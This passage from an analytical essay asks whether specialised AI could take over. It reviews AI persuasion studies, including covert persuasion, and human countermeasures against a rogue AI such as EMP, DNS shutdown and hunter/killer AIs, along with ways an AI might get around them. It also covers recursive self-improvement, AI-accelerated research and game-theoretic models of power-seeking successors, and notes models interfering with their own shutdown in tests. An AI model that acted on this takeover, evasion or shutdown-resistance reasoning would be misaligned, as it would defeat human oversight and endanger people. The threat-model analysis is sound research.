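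### Persuading people not to fight

An AI might avoid a fight by persuading the people who control its power supply. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared language models with human persuaders in typed conversations about British policy. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics and prepared in advance. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved people's opinions by 8.3 points on average, and the AI moved them by about 13. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies beat the AI's average.

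The AI also raised money for Save the Children. People with a £1 bonus to spend gave 21 pence more after talking to the AI, and 7 pence more after talking to professional canvassers, than people who had chatted about something else.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could supply. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human message length and typing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. The AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again, typically ten months later.

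It would not matter that the effect of persuasion fades if a machine needed someone to open a door only once. But its opponents could again set the conditions. They could insist on short messages, send someone with no authority to grant its requests, or refuse to talk. Changing a stranger's opinion of a policy is also not much like getting a guard to break a rule for a machine the guard already suspects.

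A machine that tries to persuade people without their noticing appears to be much less effective than one that does so openly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, it quietly argued against some participants' views of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved support for the policy by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect on that measure, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

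The chatbot found few natural openings for the subject and raised it in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, so four in ten users never encountered it. Passing mentions hardly persuaded those who did. Users also rated this chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to go on using it. Velez and colleagues had told it to be restrained, and a company that trained a model for covert persuasion might achieve more. Still, the result poses a difficulty for Bostrom's phase of covert preparation, because an AI must either argue openly and reveal what it wants or give up most of its persuasive power.

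All the AI systems in these studies were general language models. A specialised persuader would probably need much of the same breadth, since the models' advantage came from having plenty to say on any topic. Even then, its opponents' authority and the trust people had in them might matter more than its arguments.

### What people could do against an uncontrolled AI

Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in tests. AI companies are working on ways to stop their systems in an emergency, but according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system built to evade them. If the system runs in one building, people can cut the power. Vermeer's paper considers a much worse situation, in which an AI is spreading around the world, threatens people on a huge scale and can survive without human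 maintenance. Besides AI tools such as digital vermin, Vermeer discusses two measures the United States might take alone and at short notice.

One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Each explosion would strongly affect only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them. Ordinary buildings would shield many computers, and a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold. The pulses might also wreck the electricity grid that people need for their defence, and other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack.

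The other measure is to shut down the internet. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses depends on 13 root servers, run by 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. If all the servers stopped, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. This would badly disrupt a worm like Conficker, which used website names to find its instructions. A capable AI might use the numerical addresses directly or keep its own records. Cutting the physical connections would be harder to get around, but there are more than 600 active or planned undersea cables and over 1,000 sites where networks exchange traffic, as well as private links and satellites.

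Vermeer also considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would find and delete the rogue one. It might need so much independence to succeed that people could lose control of it too. It would have a large advantage in computing power, though, because its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal capacity from one machine after another.

Vermeer concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, and recommends prevention and advance planning with other countries. This is a serious warning about an AI that has already spread and can get around each obstacle, but it is much less informative about specialised systems, because Vermeer assumes most of the abilities they might lack. The harm to people matters in either case, because a government that would readily cut the power to one data centre might hesitate for days before shutting down the internet,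 and even a simple self-copying program would benefit from the delay.

People also have to know what they are fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants advised the American president on a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to work out who was responsible. Such confusion could give a specialised hacking system more time, even if the system had not planned it, especially if governments began by blaming one another.

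In an earlier project, Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined whether an AI could use nuclear war, disease or climate change to wipe out humanity. They expected to find no convincing way to do it, but concluded that it would be extremely hard, though not quite impossible. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer writes that the AI would have to adopt extinction as an aim, gain control of the necessary physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going without people to support it.

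The last requirement is especially hard for a specialised system. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and many communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger. A system built for a single attack would have done all it could by then. Finishing the task would require finding survivors in very different places and overcoming whatever each group had done to protect itself.

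## Can self-improvement turn a specialised system into a general one?

A specialised system that lacks the skills for a takeover might acquire them by improving itself. "Self-improvement" can mean either getting better at its own task or getting better at building AI. Improvement at its own task, however far it goes, seems to leave a narrow system narrow, but learning to build better AI might broaden its abilities.

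### Two loops

AlphaZero shows how a system improves at its own task. It begins by playing almost at random. Before each move, it uses its neural network to guide a search through continuations, and the search usually finds a better move than the network would have chosen alone. Training then adjusts the network to imitate the search's choices and to predict who will win. The better network makes the next search stronger, which provides better moves to imitate. DeepMind reported in 2018 that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours and the leading shogi program after two. It took 30 hours to overtake the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol.

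This loop could not have made AlphaZero general, because its learning procedure stayed the same and its games contained information only about the game being played. Its chess rating rose steeply and then levelled off. Another thousand years of practice might have made it slightly better at chess, but it would have gained no other skill.

AI research is an unusual specialism because its product can be a general system. A program that designs bridges will only produce bridges, however much it improves, but a program that designs AI might produce something with abilities that the program itself lacks. Natural selection did this when it produced people who can do physics, though it has no understanding of physics. Since 2017, researchers have used narrow programs to search for better network designs. These programs found some excellent image classifiers, but people had chosen the range of designs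 to search and the test that scored them.

A similar program could in principle try out designs and training methods on thousands of varied tasks and keep whatever scored best. If the score rewarded breadth, the program might produce a general successor, even though it remained narrow itself and understood none of the tasks. Somebody would have to supply those tasks and an enormous amount of computing power.

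### Good's argument and the growth equation

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good set out the best-known argument for recursive self-improvement. He imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpassed every human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design still better ones, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

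Good's machine is general, but his argument uses only its skill at designing machines. Benthall (2015) makes this point about Bostrom's version in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, arguing that an intelligence explosion requires only the abilities involved in increasing intelligence. A system specialised in AI research could therefore start one, if AI research can be a narrow skill.

Whether the process speeds up depends on how quickly further improvements become harder. Bostrom expresses this as

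**rate of improvement in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

where recalcitrance is the system's resistance to being improved. "Optimisation power" here means the effort that goes into improving the system, which is different from Yudkowsky's measure in bits. If the system does all the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. A simple equation covers the main possibilities:

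**dI/dt = cIʳ**

I is the system's intelligence, c is a constant, and r describes how strongly each gain contributes to the next. If effort grows in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays the same, r is 1. It is lower if improvements become harder to find, and higher if each one makes the next easier.

Under this equation, each doubling of intelligence takes 2¹⁻ʳ times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the later ones take:

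| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 years | 4 years | 8 years | 1,023 years |
| ½ | 1.4 years | 2 years | 2.8 years | About 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 6 weeks | Just under 2 years |

When r is below 1, intelligence keeps rising but its percentage growth rate falls. When r is 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, the percentage growth rate rises, and the formula reaches infinity in a finite time, which is two years for r = 2. No real system could do that, so a shortage of chips, energy or something else would have to slow the growth first.

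The value of r also depends on how one measures intelligence, which has no agreed unit. If a chess program gains 100 rating points a year, its rating rises in a straight line, so r is 0. But 400 points correspond to a tenfold increase in the odds of winning, so the same program's odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78 per cent a year, and on that measure r is 1. A claim that intelligence will "explode" therefore means little without a scale that has practical consequences, such as how long a piece of research takes.

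For a specialised system, the relevant scale is its skill at AI research, and the equation does not show whether its successors would have a broader range of skills.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated self-improvement on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI might improve itself so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this very unlikely, because innovators depend on one another. Even a company with a much better tool for making tools buys most of what it needs from other companies. Its discoveries also spread to them through sales, leaks and imitation, so the whole economy speeds up rather than just that company.

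Hanson's historical example was Douglas Engelbart, whose laboratory set out in the 1960s to use computers to improve people's ability to improve computers. The laboratory invented the mouse and anticipated much of modern personal computing, but it didn't outpace the rest of the industry. Hanson also thought that intelligence consists mostly of many pieces of knowledge and special methods, and that general principles contribute only a little. If so, a narrow system could become general only by building up its knowledge domain by domain, in competition with everyone else, rather than by discovering one brilliant design.

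Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never changed their users' brains, so the same human minds had to do the thinking in every round of improvement. An AI that redesigned itself would remove this limit. He also argued from the rise of humans, much as Bostrom did later.

Yudkowsky and Hanson returned to the argument in 2017, after DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor. Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero supported his side, because a fairly simple system had surpassed centuries of human discoveries about Go in days, without learning from human games. Hanson answered that Go was one narrow task, and that a system able to do most human jobs might still need a huge number of different tools. Hanson seems right about AlphaGo Zero.

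Language models give some support to both Yudkowsky and Hanson. A single basic design can learn law, chemistry and programming, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But it learns them from a vast amount of human writing, the kind of accumulated knowledge that Hanson emphasised, and so far no developer has pulled far ahead of the others. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a continuing comment thread on LessWrong, nostalgebraist writes that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024 and took the lead, and that Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025 and caught up.

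### Benthall's limits on prediction

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, a reply to Bostrom, Benthall observes that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the rate of improvement levels off and there is no explosion. This is the r = 0 case in the table. It could happen if a system found the easy improvements first and had to search longer for each later one.

To find out whether recalcitrance would rise, Benthall looks at prediction, since hacking a network and manipulating a person both depend partly on predicting how they will respond. He models the system as a Bayesian reasoner, which gives each hypothesis a starting probability, or "prior", and updates it as data come in. The system could improve by calculating more accurately, calculating faster, starting from a better prior or obtaining better data. But accuracy can't improve once the calculation is exact, and hardware limits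 speed. The prior is by definition what the system assumed before it saw any data, so the system has no intelligent way to choose a better one. Data have to come from the outside world. Benthall concludes that a system can't set off an intelligence explosion just by rewriting its own code, and that policymakers should pay more attention to who can collect and store data.

Limits on accuracy and speed only matter to a system that is close to them, and present-day AI seems to be far from both. Perfect Bayesian calculation is far too slow for any rich set of hypotheses, so real systems use approximations that leave plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run faster without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025,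 and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

A system that builds successors can also get around the limit on priors. It can test many designs, see which learn best, and so give its successor better starting assumptions than its own.

Benthall's point about data is much harder to answer, and it matters especially for specialised systems. AlphaZero could produce its own data because the rules of a board game determine exactly what follows from each move. But thinking about Go will not produce facts about chemistry or the intentions of a town council, so a Go program would need information from outside the game to become general, however often it rewrote its code. Such information is now easy to find because people have put so much of their knowledge online, but the program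 would have to work out that it needed it, or somebody would have to supply it.

### AI's contribution to its own development

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows how this kind of loop can work. People give it a program and an automatic test. Gemini, Google's family of language models, suggests changes to the program, the test scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. AlphaEvolve found a better way to assign jobs to Google's computers, which recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's worldwide computing resources. It also simplified a circuit in one of Google's forthcoming AI chips and made a piece of code used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

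Gemini had therefore helped to speed up its own training, but only slightly. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1 per cent, and each would probably be harder to find than the last. AlphaEvolve's suggestions come from a language model that was already general, and the automatic test confines that model to one narrow problem at a time, so AlphaEvolve is not an example of a specialised system becoming general.

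By the autumn of 2026 AI was contributing far more. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI's help with the research.

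The estimate is quite uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times if other developers' models are included. Progress on tasks with clear answers may also be a poor guide to progress on messier work. Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't fully check why METR gives AI so much of the credit.

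One rival explanation comes from nostalgebraist, who suspects that Anthropic's models began improving faster because the company started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. Nobody attributed OpenAI's similar acceleration in 2024 to help from AI agents, which were not yet good enough. METR accepts that other factors probably mattered in late 2025 but thinks AI accounts for most of the present speed-up. The published data can't settle the disagreement, but the next year or two might, because a strong feedback loop should keep raising the rate of progress, while a new training method should raise it only once.

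### From faster research to runaway growth

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, if METR is right, Anthropic's researchers must have become much more than twice as productive. Models improve through better software and more computing power for training. If better software alone doubled the overall pace, software must be improving about two to three times as fast as before. Software research needs both labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied the researchers' labour by about four to nine. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because the easier improvements have already been made. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

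The square root also explains why even a very large speed-up might not lead to runaway progress. Suppose the supply of chips for experiments is fixed and every doubling of a model's capability makes further improvements twice as hard. To reach r = 1, the rate of progress would have to double whenever capability doubled. That would take four times the research effort, and therefore sixteen times the labour. If labour rose only eightfold, r would be about ½ and each doubling of capability would take 1.4 times as long as the last.

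In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson of Forethought takes METR's finding as strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research soon, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating on a fixed supply of computing power. Better models have added more research labour than he had expected. Shortages of computing power for experiments have not prevented a doubling in speed, but he thinks they could become a serious obstacle later. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, which would slow progress if those runs could not grow.

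METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and forecasters have recently been too cautious. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Runaway growth is therefore a serious possibility, but a single doubling of speed is not enough evidence to estimate r.

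### The work that people still do

People still do much of the work in the self-improvement loop. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. Claude models assigned the ratings behind these estimates, so the exact percentages should be treated with some caution, but the rise over six months is too large to dismiss.

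Human researchers mainly choose which problems to work on and which results to trust. In one experiment, Anthropic asked a team of Claude agents to find out how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could achieve. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent of the gap, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

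Claude's judgement is improving too. Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments when its researchers had gone off course and asked models to suggest the next step. Another model, which could see how each session had ended, rated Opus 4.5's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent of the time. Picking these moments favoured the models, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than the researchers in general.

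Even if humans do only a small share of the work, they can still limit the speed of the whole self-improvement loop. If a tenth of the work depended on human judgement and AI could not speed it up, research could never go more than ten times as fast, even if AI did the rest instantly. People also raise the money, buy the chips and build the data centres.

Claude was already general before it took on this work, as was the Gemini model behind AlphaEvolve. AI research probably draws on even more subjects than hacking does. It involves programming, mathematics, reading papers and judging whether a surprising result is real, so a system that can lead it may need to be fairly broad from the start. A specialised system could still contribute by searching for better designs, but people or a general AI would have to choose what to search for.

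### Whether an AI would want a stronger successor

An AI that could build a more capable AI might decide not to. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), Joshua Gans models a world where the strong can take everything from the weak. People's strength ranges from 0 to 1, and a newly built paperclip AI has a strength of 0. It can spend resources to reach a strength of y and then seize everything that weaker people own. It chooses y to maximise

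**resources owned by people weaker than y − cost of reaching y**

If each increase in strength always gains the AI more resources than it uses up, and the AI can make each increase with resources it has already seized, it will continue until it owns everything.

Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs with their own goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in it. The paperclip AI therefore has the same control problem with a power-seeking AI that people have with the paperclip AI. The specialist would pursue power rather than paperclips, soon become stronger than its maker, and take its maker's steel without giving anything back. The paperclip AI predicts this and never switches the specialist on. It does create AIs to research better ways of making paperclips, because they have no means of seizing anything. The paperclip AI still has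 to trade for its steel, so its existence leaves nobody worse off.

The paperclip AI might try to build a power-seeker whose goal was to hand over everything it gained. Gans thinks this would fail because the power-seeker could never be certain that its job was finished and could not turn itself back on once switched off. It would therefore keep gathering power in case its maker needed more.

This conclusion depends on betrayal being almost certain. Suppose the paperclip AI could make 100 tonnes of paperclips by trading, or a million tonnes with the help of a loyal power-seeker. If it cared only about the expected number of paperclips, it would take the gamble whenever the chance of loyalty was better than one in 10,000.

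Peter Salib, a legal scholar, makes a related argument in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024). An improved AI might threaten the original, just as a very capable AI might threaten people. An AI that understood this but had not worked out how to make its successor share its goals would have good reason not to create one. Salib's argument applies to any improvement that might change the AI's goals, including a change the AI makes to itself, and doesn't require the division of labour that Gans assumes.

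Both arguments are much weaker against an AI that can improve itself without creating a rival. Gans accepts this and says the takeover result would hold again if an AI could change itself and stay committed to its original goal. Some improvements meet this condition. When AlphaEvolve sped up part of Gemini's training, the new code did the same calculation in less time. A paperclip AI could likewise run faster, search further ahead or use more computers without changing whatever represents its goal.

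Learning an unfamiliar domain is riskier for the AI. In a neural network, the same numbers may hold both its skills and its goals, so retraining it on diplomacy or chemistry could change those goals. The arguments of Gans and Salib therefore apply best to the step that would turn a specialised system into a general one. The AI might avoid this risk by leaving its network unchanged and using separate tools, as a language-model agent can use Stockfish to play chess.

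But an AI can hold back from building a successor only if it understands that the successor might have different goals. A general system might understand this. A narrow program that searches for better AI designs represents only designs and scores, so it would produce a dangerous successor as readily as a harmless one. An AI's reluctance also matters little while Anthropic and its competitors decide when to train the next model, since they can train it even if the current one would prefer to have no successor.
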